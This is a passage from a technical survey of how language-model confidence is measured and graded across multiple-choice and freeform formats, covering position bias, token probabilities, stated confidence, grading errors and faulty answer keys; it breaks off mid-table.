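pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

A τ above 1 makes the probabilities more even. For example, a τ of 2 turns 90%, 5%, 3% and 2% into about 64%, 15%, 12% and 10%. The ranking of the options doesn't change, so the model gives the same answer, and its confidence still can't fall below 1/k. Kumaran and colleagues chose the τ that gave the lowest ECE on 1,000 questions and ran their main experiments on a different 1,000.

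Kumaran and colleagues also describe AUROC as unaffected by temperature scaling. This is always true with two options, but with more, scaling can change which questions the model is most confident about, and AUROC depends on that order. Suppose the options have probabilities of 62%, 13%, 13% and 12% on one question, and 60%, 38%, 1% and 1% on another. With a τ of 2, the top values become 42% and 49%, which reverses their order. They calculated AUROC after scaling, so their figures are right for the confidence they used. A study that calculated it before scaling could get a slightly different result from the same answers.

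### Letter and position bias

A model may tend to pick the letter A, or whichever option comes first, regardless of the option's content. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* by placing the right answer at A for every MMLU question, then at B, C and D. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst positions.

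| Model | Direct answer | Asked to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Step-by-step prompting reduced the bias for most models, and DeepSeek-V3.2 showed almost none in its "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length before answering. GPT-5.2, however, still had a difference of 20.8 points on Chinese questions with step-by-step prompting. Researchers also often read letter probabilities directly after the question, where the bias tends to be larger. Putting five worked examples before each question raised the difference for Qwen3-1.7B to 56.9 points.

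Li and colleagues measured accuracy, but the same preference must also affect letter probabilities, because the model uses them to choose its answer. A model that favours A will be overconfident when it answers A and underconfident when it answers D. Their experiment moved the letter and the position together, so it can't show whether the models favoured the letter or the position. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites earlier evidence that the letter matters more. It describes reordering the options as the only workable remedy when a model's interface returns text without probabilities.

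A researcher who has the model's probabilities can ask the question several times with the options rotated, then average each option's probability across the letters it was given. Putting every option in every position once takes as many runs as there are options. Freeform answers have no letters, so they don't need this correction.

### Reading probabilities from a written answer

"Michio Sugeno" takes several tokens, and the model gives each one a probability based on the text before it. Suppose the name has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.98, 0.6 and 0.99. The probability of the whole name is their product, about 0.29. Longer answers have more factors and therefore tend to have lower products, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead:

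length-normalised probability = exp[(1/n) Σ log pᵢ],

where n is the number of tokens. In this example it is 0.73.

Neither number is the model's probability that Sugeno won the award. The product is too low because the probability is split among all the wordings the model could have used, including "Sugeno", "Professor Michio Sugeno" and "The award went to Michio Sugeno". In a multiple-choice question, one letter stands for all of these wordings.

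A different problem with the geometric mean is that predictable tokens raise it. Suppose a model gives the first token of a name a probability of 0.3, and the remaining tokens follow with certainty. The product is 0.3 however long the name is, but the geometric mean is 0.55 for a two-token name and 0.74 for a four-token one. The longer name scores higher because it has more predictable tokens, although the model is no more confident in it. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) accordingly describes the measure as reflecting only how likely the model is to generate a sequence.

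In *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026), a Llama model's average length-normalised probability on 2,860 questions was 57.5 points higher than its accuracy. Accuracy was 1.0% in the lowest-scoring tenth of answers and only 24.1% in the highest-scoring tenth. The paper bases its comparisons on AUROC and other measures of ranking, and uses ECE and the Brier score to describe the score's scale. This is sensible, although the ranking can also be wrong if some answers are longer or more predictable than others.

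### The same answer after different prompts

The probability of a written answer also depends on the prompt before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* measured this in 20 combinations of five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four question sets. Each model gave a short answer and a stated probability. The researchers then kept the answer, the stated probability and the grade fixed, and recalculated the answer's length-normalised probability after other prompts.

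| Prompt before the answer | Mean token probability | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| An instruction to give only a short answer | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The original request for an answer and its probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in all three rows, so it looks better than token probability when the prompt is just the question and worse with either of the other prompts. The models' knowledge and answers are also the same in all three rows.

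Average ECE was almost the same after the question alone (0.309) as after the original prompt (0.308), even though the direction of the miscalibration usually reversed. Average token probability was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the question alone and above it in all 20 after the original prompt. ECE for a single combination rose or fell by 0.287 on average.

Most of the improvement in AUROC comes from the instruction to keep the answer short. Without it, a model may be about to write a full sentence, so it may give a bare name a low probability even if it is sure of the answer. Also asking for a probability hardly changed AUROC. The original prompt has a further advantage because the models wrote these answers in response to it. When scored after the original prompt, answers the models had given to the short-answer instruction averaged 0.187 lower than answers they had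 given to the original prompt.

The researchers also recalibrated the token probabilities from one prompt using a correction fitted to those from another. With isotonic regression, one of their two fitting methods, the Brier score was 0.124 to 0.149 worse than with a correction fitted to the right prompt. A developer who changes the wording of a prompt would therefore need to fit the correction again.

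The study repeated the experiment on two of the question sets, SciQ and MMLU, with four options listed for each question. The table shows the average change in the ECE and AUROC of token probability when the prompt also asks for a probability.

| Format and starting prompt | Change in ECE | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Freeform, question alone | 0.287 | 0.189 |
| Freeform, short-answer instruction | 0.113 | 0.050 |
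| Four options, letter-only instruction | 0.071 | 0.043 |

The four-option prompt already told the model to reply with only a letter, so the second row is the fairer comparison for judging whether listing the options makes token probability more stable. The difference there is much smaller than the one between the first and last rows. The four-option average also depends heavily on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Its ECE changed by 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU, while no other model's changed by more than 0.057. Without Qwen3.5-9B, the average is 0.027.

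For most of these models, then, letter probabilities changed little when the prompt also asked for a confidence level. It is less clear how much of this is due to the list of options, because the four-option results leave out two of the question sets, and the models found the four-option questions easier (65% to 96% correct) than the freeform versions.

### Counting repeated answers

Sampling agreement can be measured without access to token probabilities, but the model's choice of words must be somewhat random so that repeated answers can differ. With listed options, measuring agreement only requires counting how often the model picks each letter. Changing the order of the options between runs still helps, because otherwise a model that always picks A would appear certain.

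Agreement is the share of a model's repeated responses that give its most common answer. With k options, it can't fall below 1/k, and in small samples it is usually well above that. If a model picks one of four options at random ten times, agreement will average about 42%. Random picks are right 25% of the time on average, so the model looks overconfident by 17 points. Without a list of options, a model guessing among thousands of names may give ten different answers, for an agreement of 10%.

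Freeform responses also have to be grouped by meaning. Suppose ten responses to the Rosenblatt question are "Michio Sugeno" four times, "Sugeno" twice, "Prof. Michio Sugeno" once and "Kazuo Tanaka" three times. Agreement is 40% if only identical strings count and 70% if the three forms of Sugeno's name count as one answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups responses with a function that reduces each one to its meaning, and calls the largest group's share of the responses the "semantic confidence".

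A function that decides whether freeform answers match can make mistakes. If it treats two forms of one person's name as different answers, measured confidence is too low, and if it treats two people's names as the same answer, measured confidence is too high. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) criticises existing methods for depending on rules written for particular tasks. Two studies with different rules could get different levels of agreement from the same responses, which can't happen when the responses are option letters.

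### Questions with several right answers

Even when responses are grouped perfectly, agreement can be too low if a question has more than one right answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to name an over-the-counter drug for a headache. Of 20 responses, six are acetaminophen, 12 are ibuprofen and two are wrong. If the model's answer is acetaminophen, agreement is only 30%, although 90% of the responses are right.

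To study this, they built MACE, a set of 12,000 freeform questions on six topics, including awards, rivers and mathematics. The questions have one, two, four or six right answers, with 3,000 of each kind. Many follow a template such as "Name one person who received this award between these years", and a wider range of years allows more right answers without changing the wording. The researchers tested 15 ways of measuring confidence on models from four families. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 70B, in per cent.

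| Right answers | Accuracy | Sampling agreement | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 77.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 76.4 | 94.7 |
| 4 | 59.9 | 40.2 | 73.0 | 93.1 |
| 6 | 61.7 | 35.9 | 71.0 | 92.3 |

Accuracy rose when questions had more right answers, while all three kinds of confidence fell. Sampling agreement went from 3 points above accuracy to 26 points below it. Stated confidence fell by only 2.5 points and was far too high throughout, though its gap from accuracy narrowed as accuracy rose.

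Agreement fell more for models with more knowledge. It fell by 15.4 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 5.6 for the 8B version, probably because a model that can name only one of six prizewinners keeps naming the same person. Low agreement can therefore mean that a model has little knowledge or that it can give several right answers.

Wang and colleagues propose to add up the probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of using only the most common one. In the full version, they group the responses by meaning, add the token probabilities within each group, discard groups below a threshold, and add up the rest:

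confidence = Σ P(group), over groups with P(group) above the threshold.

If a model is split between two right answers, both now count towards its confidence. Confidence stays low when the model spreads its probability over many unlikely answers, since the samples then cover only a small part of the total. The method worked almost equally well without a threshold, which also makes grouping unnecessary. However, the method needs token probabilities. Replacing them with each group's share of the samples, with no threshold, gave every question a confidence of 100%, so AUROC was exactly 0.5.

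| Method, Llama 3.1 70B | AUROC, one right answer | AUROC, all four kinds mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed aggregation, no threshold | 0.805 | 0.767 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Token probability | 0.809 | 0.738 |
| Stated confidence | 0.584 | 0.558 |

The aggregation method had the highest AUROC on the mixed questions, but its lead over ordinary agreement was only 0.014. These results measure only discrimination, although Wang and colleagues call this an improvement in calibration.

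The method should also have trouble with questions that have only one right answer. If a model is evenly split between two names, their probabilities may add up to nearly 100%, although at most half of its responses can be right. This did little harm to AUROC, which was about the same as for agreement on these questions, but it would matter more to someone who read the confidence as a probability.

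Mixing the four kinds of question lowers AUROC because questions with more right answers have higher accuracy but lower confidence. The last section described the opposite effect, where mixing four-option and ten-option questions raised AUROC. Both effects occur because the questions differ in a feature that affects both confidence and accuracy. A multiple-choice version of MACE with one right option per question would avoid the problem, since the test's author would already have chosen which right answer to offer.

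### Asking for a number

Verbalised confidence avoids most of these differences, because the same question, "How confident are you, from 0 to 100?", can follow either an option letter or a freeform answer. But models use very little of the scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Each model used between 15 and 28 different numbers, mostly multiples of five. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

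The clustering appeared with and without options. The first two columns below give the share of responses that used a model's three most common confidence values, on four-option MMLU questions and on GSM8K mathematics problems, where the model writes the answer itself. The last two columns give ECE on different confidence scales, averaged over MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions.

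| Model | Top three values, MMLU | Top three values, GSM8K | ECE, 0–100 scale | ECE, 0–20 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83.2% | 85.8% | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 93.4% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.5% | 80.2% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.1% | 83.4% | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.2% | 90.1% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-30B | 89.5% | 92.5% | 0.17 | 0.15 |

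Every model clustered 2 to 4 points more on the freeform problems. The two tests also differ in subject, so the format may not be the reason.

Dai and Wang also tried scales from 0–5 to 0–50, and 0–20 gave the lowest ECE for all six models. Unusual ranges worked badly. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models' ratings stayed near the top instead of spreading out, and on a scale from 0 to 73 they were still multiples of five 71% to 83% of the time. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's responses were clearly outside the range.

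The paper favors the 0–20 scale mainly because it raises the M-ratio. However, the paper computes both d′ and meta-d′ from the confidence given to right and wrong answers, so the ratio has the flaw described in the section on two-way measures. The ECE results are better evidence, though they may not extend to other models and formats. *I-CALM* tried four confidence scales with GPT-4o mini on PopQA, a set of freeform questions about mostly obscure facts, and found no advantage for 0–20. ECE was 0.41 on both the 0–20 and 0–100 scales, and 0.38 on 0–1.

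Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is worded. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* gave models two correct forms of the same answer to TriviaQA questions. The models' confidence was 11 points higher on average for TriviaQA's standard form than for the first alternative listed. A plausible wrong answer received only about 6 points less than the right one, averaged over all four question sets. The wording of the answers is the same for every model in a multiple-choice test but varies by model in a freeform test.

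### Stated confidence and letter probabilities on the same questions

*I-CALM* compared stated confidence with the probability of the chosen letter on the 7,870 MMLU-Pro questions from the last section. GPT-4o mini answered each question ten times, and the researchers took the median of each measure. They repeated this with five wordings of the prompt. In biology, the Brier score was 0.16 to 0.17 for stated confidence and 0.17 to 0.18 for letter probability. The two were also close in most of the other eight subjects, and the paper concludes that they perform comparably.

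This conclusion overrates stated confidence in engineering, where about 59% of the answers were wrong. The Brier scores were again almost the same, but ECE was 0.47 to 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.30 to 0.34 for letter probability. The difference seems even larger in law, but the letter probability figures there are inconsistent. With 61% of answers wrong, a Brier score of 0.559 implies an ECE of at least about 0.27, but the paper reports 0.231. The researchers may have combined responses differently when calculating the two numbers.

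Smaller models show a much wider gap. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, where they got 16% to 29% of the questions right. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their letter probabilities on the same questions. For Mistral 7B, ECE was 0.71 with stated confidence and 0.13 with letter probability. On easier tests, most of which had fewer options, neither kind of confidence was consistently better.

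Models can also fail to give a usable number. With one wording of the prompt, Mistral 7B produced a readable confidence level in fewer than 1% of its responses on two of the five tests. Letter probabilities are available even when the model doesn't follow the instruction, so a comparison of letter probabilities with stated confidence should use only questions that have both.

### Comparisons that change the instrument

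When a study compares formats, the method of measuring confidence may change along with the task.

| Comparison | What changes in the measurement |
|---|---|
| Letter probability, 4 or 10 options | The minimum falls from 25% to 10% |
| Letter probability or written-answer probability | The formula, the minimum, and the effects of length and wording |
| Agreement among letters or written answers | The minimum, and the need to group answers by meaning |
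| Stated confidence in any two formats | Nothing, if the request and scale are the same |
| Letter probability or stated confidence | The whole method, even if the questions are identical |

The second row is the most serious case because a difference in ECE between letter probabilities on a four-option test and length-normalised probabilities on a freeform one could come entirely from the two formulas. AUROC is less affected, but *Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows that the prompt alone can change it by 0.19. Temperature scaling is designed to lower ECE, so applying it to only one format adds another difference.

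Stated confidence can be obtained the same way in both formats, but the values are coarse and many models are heavily overconfident. A researcher can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "True". This works whether the answer is a letter or a name, and the two possible replies are always the same. On the MACE questions with one right answer, this method gave Llama 3.1 70B an AUROC of 0.729, compared with 0.584 for stated confidence and 0.809 for the probability of the written answer. Researchers comparing formats may therefore have to accept a weaker measure of confidence to use the same one throughout.

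## How does the grading of freeform answers change the result?

The answer format also changes how researchers decide whether an answer is right, and AUROC, ECE and the Brier score all depend on that decision. On a multiple-choice test, a program compares the model's letter with the answer key, but a correct freeform answer can be worded in many ways. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) describes multiple choice as a way around this problem, because it reduces the set of acceptable answers to one. To grade freeform answers, researchers need either a rule or a judge.

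### Five ways to grade a name

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference answer, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. An alias list adds other accepted forms, such as a surname alone. String similarity accepts an answer that shares enough characters with the reference, and containment accepts one that includes the reference anywhere in its text. A language model grader is given the question, the reference and the answer, and classifies whether the answer means the same thing as the reference.

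The table applies these methods to the Rosenblatt Award question, where the reference answer is "Michio Sugeno". The alias list also includes "Sugeno", while similarity and containment use only the full name. The last column shows the grades expected if the language model grades sensibly.

| Answer | Exact match | Alias list | 85% similarity | Containment | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
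| Sugeno | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Michio Sugano | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| It was Professor Michio Sugeno | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Not Michio Sugeno but Kazuo Tanaka | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

Grading by similarity accepts the misspelled answer in the second row, but it would also accept "World War I" for "World War II", since the two are 96% similar. The results also depend on the similarity threshold. Published studies that grade by ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences, have used thresholds from 0.1 to 1.

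### What random errors do to AUROC and ECE

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 freeform questions right, and its confidence has a true AUROC of 0.85. The grader rejects all 40 wrong answers but also rejects 30% of the right ones, chosen at random. It therefore marks 42 answers right and 58 wrong, and 18 of those 58 are actually right.

An accepted answer has higher confidence than a real error 85% of the time. It has higher confidence than a rejected right answer only half of the time, because both are right. Measured AUROC is therefore

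(40/58) × 0.85 + (18/58) × 0.5 = 0.74.

More generally, let r be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and w the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to confidence, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (r + w − 1)(true AUROC − 0.5).

This is a shorter form of a result in Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. The grader in this example lowers AUROC by marking some correct answers wrong. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests have a similar effect because they are marked right.

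*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula for a grader that errs at random with probability p: measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p. The formula is exact only when half of the answers are right. The next table shows how much the measured AUROC depends on the model's accuracy when a grader misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones.

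| Model's accuracy | Measured AUROC (true value 0.85) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.78 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.67 |

Suppose a grader misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the model's accuracy is 95%, the grader rejects as many right answers as wrong ones, so half of the answers marked wrong are right. Likewise, half of the answers marked right are wrong if the model's accuracy is 5%. A grader that is reliable enough for a test of medium difficulty may therefore be too unreliable for a very easy or very hard one.

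Grading errors also affect measured calibration. In the first example, measured accuracy falls from 60% to 42%. If the model was perfectly calibrated, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.18 and it appears overconfident. If it had instead stated 42% confidence in every answer, it would have been underconfident by 18 points, but the faulty grading would give it an ECE of 0.

### Errors linked to length or confidence

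Random grading errors pull AUROC towards 0.5 for every kind of confidence, so with enough data they don't change which kind has the highest AUROC. Grading errors linked to confidence can move AUROC in either direction. In the first section's table of 100 answers, 48 of the 60 right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones had high confidence. Suppose a grader rejects 12 of the right answers.

| Right answers rejected | AUROC | ECE |
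|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 12 at random | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| The 12 with low confidence | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 12 with high confidence | 0.64 | 0.22 |

The grader makes the same number of mistakes in the last three rows, but AUROC ranges from 0.64 to 0.88. ECE doesn't vary because this model is overconfident in both groups, so each rejected answer adds the same amount to the total gap.

Answer length can affect both confidence and grades. The product of an answer's token probabilities tends to be lower for longer answers, and grading rules based on word overlap often penalise longer answers for their extra words. Long answers therefore tend to have low confidence and be marked wrong even when they are right, which makes AUROC too high.

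Santilli and colleagues tested for this effect using eight measures of confidence, seven grading rules, four models and four question sets. Answer length alone was competitive with real measures of confidence when grading relied on word overlap or numerical representations of meaning, but it came last when language models graded the answers. Language-model graders also agreed best with people on a sample of 450 answers. Santilli and colleagues recommend these graders, but advise checking them against human judgements on each new task.

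Language-model graders can be biased against hedged answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing their content. On 844 right answers written by GPT-4, Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of the originals but only 47.8% of the hedged versions. The larger Llama 3 70B accepted 94.8% of the originals and 91.8% of the hedged versions, and human judges showed no such bias. Newer models may do better. But if a researcher measures confidence by how much a model hedges, a biased grader would make hedging look like a better sign of error than it is. Removing expressions of confidence before grading would avoid this.

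Researchers can also make a measure of confidence look better by choosing the grading rule that favours it. Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each measure ranked in the top three across their question sets, first with an average over several language-model graders and then with whichever rule suited the measure best. Perplexity, which ranks answers by their length-normalised probability, rose from 12.5% to 44.4%, and answer length rose from 31.2% to 56.2%. Ielanskyi and colleagues propose calculating AUROC separately with several graders and averaging the results. The results varied about half as much with four graders as with one, but averaging can't remove a bias that all the graders share.

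### Cacioli's correction

A length bias of this kind undermined a main finding of Cacioli's study of 224,000 freeform answers. The original scorer accepted an answer if it matched an alias exactly or was at least 85% similar to one. It often rejected right answers written as full sentences, which some models wrote more often than others. In a check against 1,200 human judgements, the scorer had rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's.

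Cacioli then added a containment rule, which also accepts an answer if an alias appears in it as an unbroken sequence of words. Agreement with people rose from 0.76 to 0.86, with 1.4% false positives. The table shows the effect on TriviaQA. "Information" in the table is the normalised mutual information between confidence and correctness.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Information before | Information after |
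|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-trained | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Correcting the grading raised accuracy by between 2.7 and 13.3 points. Mistral had been the least accurate model, but its confidence had been the most informative. After the correction, it was more accurate than the base version of Llama 3, and its confidence ranked third in informativeness. On Natural Questions, the informativeness of its confidence fell from 0.243 to 0.085.

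The earlier version of the paper reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence, with a rank correlation of −1.00. Relabelling changed the correlation to −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions, and Cacioli withdrew the claim. With only four models, even −0.80 could easily arise by chance.

Mistral's AUROC also fell, from 0.855 to 0.792. If the scorer had rejected right answers at random, correcting the labels would have raised the AUROC, so the right answers it rejected must have tended to have low confidence, as in the third row of the table of rejected answers.

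Several other findings survived:

- The models still differ in whether confidence varies more among right answers or among wrong ones, and their order is the same on both question sets.
- Confidence is least informative on science and technology questions, now for all four models.
- Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, lowers accuracy but hardly changes how informative confidence is for three of the four.
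- The link between information and the accuracy gained by abstaining became stronger, with the rank correlation rising from 0.80 to 1.00.

The corrected labels still contain errors. People judged another 630 answers from seven models, and 18.4% of those that the new scorer rejected were right. This rate varied by a factor of 2.4 between models. For example, if 10% of one model's rejected answers and 24% of another's were right, and these errors were random, a true AUROC of 0.85 for both models would be measured as about 0.82 and 0.77. That gap is larger than the one between Mistral and Gemma 2 on TriviaQA (0.792 and 0.760), so the order of models with similar AUROCs in this study remains uncertain.

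### Exact match and the choice between two kinds of confidence

A stricter rule can also change which kind of confidence looks better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* normally accepts an answer if it contains the reference answer or is contained in it. The researchers regraded the answers by exact match in 15 combinations of model and question set, leaving out TruthfulQA, where exact match accepted fewer than 5% of answers. Average accuracy fell from 49.3% to 38.7%. Nobody checked the answers by hand, so the true accuracy is unknown.

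The table shows how far the stricter rule moved the difference between stated confidence and token probability, on average.

| Prompt before the answer | Change in the ECE difference | Change in the AUROC difference |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.181 | 0.033 |
| The original request for an answer and its probability | 0.005 | 0.027 |

An example explains the contrast in ECE. Suppose accuracy falls from 50% to 40% and stated confidence is 90%, so stated confidence goes from 40 points too high to 50. If token probability is 20%, it goes from 30 points too low to 20, and its advantage over stated confidence grows from 10 points to 30. If token probability is 70%, it goes from 20 points too high to 30, and its advantage stays at 20 points.

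The real data followed this pattern. When models were given only the question, token probability was below accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations, while stated confidence was above it in all 15. The stricter rule therefore favoured token probability every time. For three models on SciQ, the measure with the lower ECE changed from stated confidence under containment to token probability under exact match. With the original prompt, both kinds of confidence were above accuracy, so the rule made little difference.

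### How often do language-model graders disagree with people?

On short answers, recent language-model graders can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, had two people check Gemini 2.5 Flash's grading of 400 answers from five question sets, including SimpleQA. The grader agreed with one person on 98.8% of answers and with the other on 96.2%, while the two people agreed with each other on 97.5%. Agreement was similar for Gemini's own answers and GPT-4o's, so there was no sign of bias toward its own answers. Half of the sampled answers were right and half wrong, the mix in which grading errors distort AUROC least. The distortion is greater when a model gets few questions right, as early models did on Humanity's Last Exam, because even a few wrongly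 accepted answers can make up much of the group marked right.

Grading is much more reliable when the grader sees a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. On mathematics problems, DeepSeek V3 scored 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, agreement for the best graders with a reference was within the range of agreement between people. When leading models graded without a reference, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough to answer without options and had a single right answer, which removed more than half of the questions. Agreement would probably be lower on the questions they removed.

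Graders that have a reference answer often err in the other direction. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, a language-model grader agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It rejected right answers in 10.8% of cases, partly because it was stricter than people about correct answers that lacked detail, and accepted wrong ones in only 0.9%. If these errors were unrelated to confidence, they would lower a true AUROC of 0.85 to about 0.75, nearly as large a drop as in the first example.

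*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) found a similar imbalance when it checked its automatic grader against a language model rather than people. The grader's estimated error rate was 4.6% for answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 5.8% for those from Gemma 4 12B, and most of the errors were right answers marked wrong. An overall agreement rate doesn't show this imbalance, so a study should report the two kinds of error separately, preferably for each model it compares.

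### Wrong answer keys

Even a perfect grader will mark right answers wrong if the answer key is wrong, and this affects multiple-choice tests too. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of the questions on a 1,000-question multiple-choice test, and a model picks the truly right option 95% of the time. About 28 of its right answers are marked wrong, along with about 50 real errors. More than a third of the answers marked wrong are then right, and this share grows as the model improves. If the key's errors were spread at random, a true AUROC of 0.85 would fall to about 0.72. Freeform keys can also be incomplete, listing only one of several right answers.

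Humanity's Last Exam has far more faulty items than this example. *HLE-Verified* cites a 2025 estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. In its own review of all 2,500 questions, experts approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation accompanying the answer, so they don't affect scores.

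The next table covers text-only questions whose wording or answer the experts changed. Calibration error is the squared-gap variant that the exam uses.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 63% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 59% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 74% | 45% |

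For each model, calibration error fell by about as much as accuracy rose, which suggests that much of the apparent overconfidence on these questions came from faulty items. On the full text-only exam, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 33.4% to 43.3% and its calibration error fell from 45% to 36%, so it was still substantially overconfident.

The improvement comes from both the corrected answer keys and the experts' rewriting of unclear questions. On questions with faulty wording, the models' average confidence rose by about 2 to 11 points after the repair. Language models also suggested some of the corrections, although experts made the final decisions. If the experts sometimes adopted a wrong answer that several models shared, the revised exam would make those models look more accurate and better calibrated than they are.

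## What did a study spanning all four formats find?

Kumaran's June 2026 study covered all four answer formats. Its main aim was to find out whether a model's stated confidence predicts that an answer is right, or mainly that the model will stand by it. Comparing formats was not the main aim, but the supplementary tables give separate results for each test set, which provide some evidence for comparing confidence across formats.

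### Answering, rating and committing

The model first answered a question. In a new call, it received the question and its answer and chose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). Kumaran scored each label as the midpoint of its range, so the highest possible confidence was 95%. In a third call, the model received the question and answer again, but not its confidence rating, and chose whether to give the user the answer or abstain. The standard prompt for this step included a call for caution and a warning that some questions had no correct option. Reasoning models also received their earlier reasoning in both later calls.

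Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B answered without reasoning. Each answered 2,000 four-option SimpleQA questions (500 for Qwen) and 500 MMLU-Pro questions, and rated its confidence from 0 to 100 in a separate call. Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen3 235B in its thinking mode answered with reasoning. These four models answered 500 questions from each of the four test sets, except that Gemini answered 1,000 from SimpleQA.

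The request for stated confidence was essentially the same in every format, but the method for token probability was not.

| Questions | Where Kumaran took the probability | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, no reasoning | At the model's answer | Temperature scaling |
| SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, with reasoning | After 95% of the reasoning | Temperature scaling |
| SuperGPQA, with reasoning | After all of the reasoning | Temperature scaling |
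| Humanity's Last Exam, with reasoning | From the written answer | Platt scaling |

Platt scaling turns a score x into a probability with a fitted S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + exp(−(ax + b))). For Gemini, the only model with usable data on the exam, a was 1.44 and b was −0.46. If x is an ordinary log-probability, which can't be above zero, the adjusted confidence can't exceed 39%. This helps explain why Gemini's ECE was only 0.022 on an exam where it got 32% right. Although the confidence was well calibrated, it barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55.

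### The decision-truth gap

Kumaran's main measure compares two AUROCs for the same answers:

decision-truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness.

AUROC for correctness is the measure used throughout the earlier sections. AUROC for abstention is the probability that a randomly chosen answer the model stands by has higher confidence than a randomly chosen one it withholds. If the gap is positive, meaning AUROC for abstention is higher than AUROC for correctness, confidence predicts whether the model withholds an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

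The 100 answers in the first section show how a gap can arise. Suppose the model commits to its 60 high-confidence answers and abstains on the other 40. Confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its AUROC for correctness is still 0.75. This gap of 0.25 arises even though the model only applies a cut-off to an imperfect estimate of correctness.

### Four and ten options without reasoning

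The table shows the results for the non-reasoning models. "Stated" refers to the ten labels.

| Model | Options | Accuracy | AUROC for correctness, token | AUROC for correctness, stated | Gap, token | Gap, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 4 | 54% | 0.62 | 0.56 | +0.14 | +0.23 |
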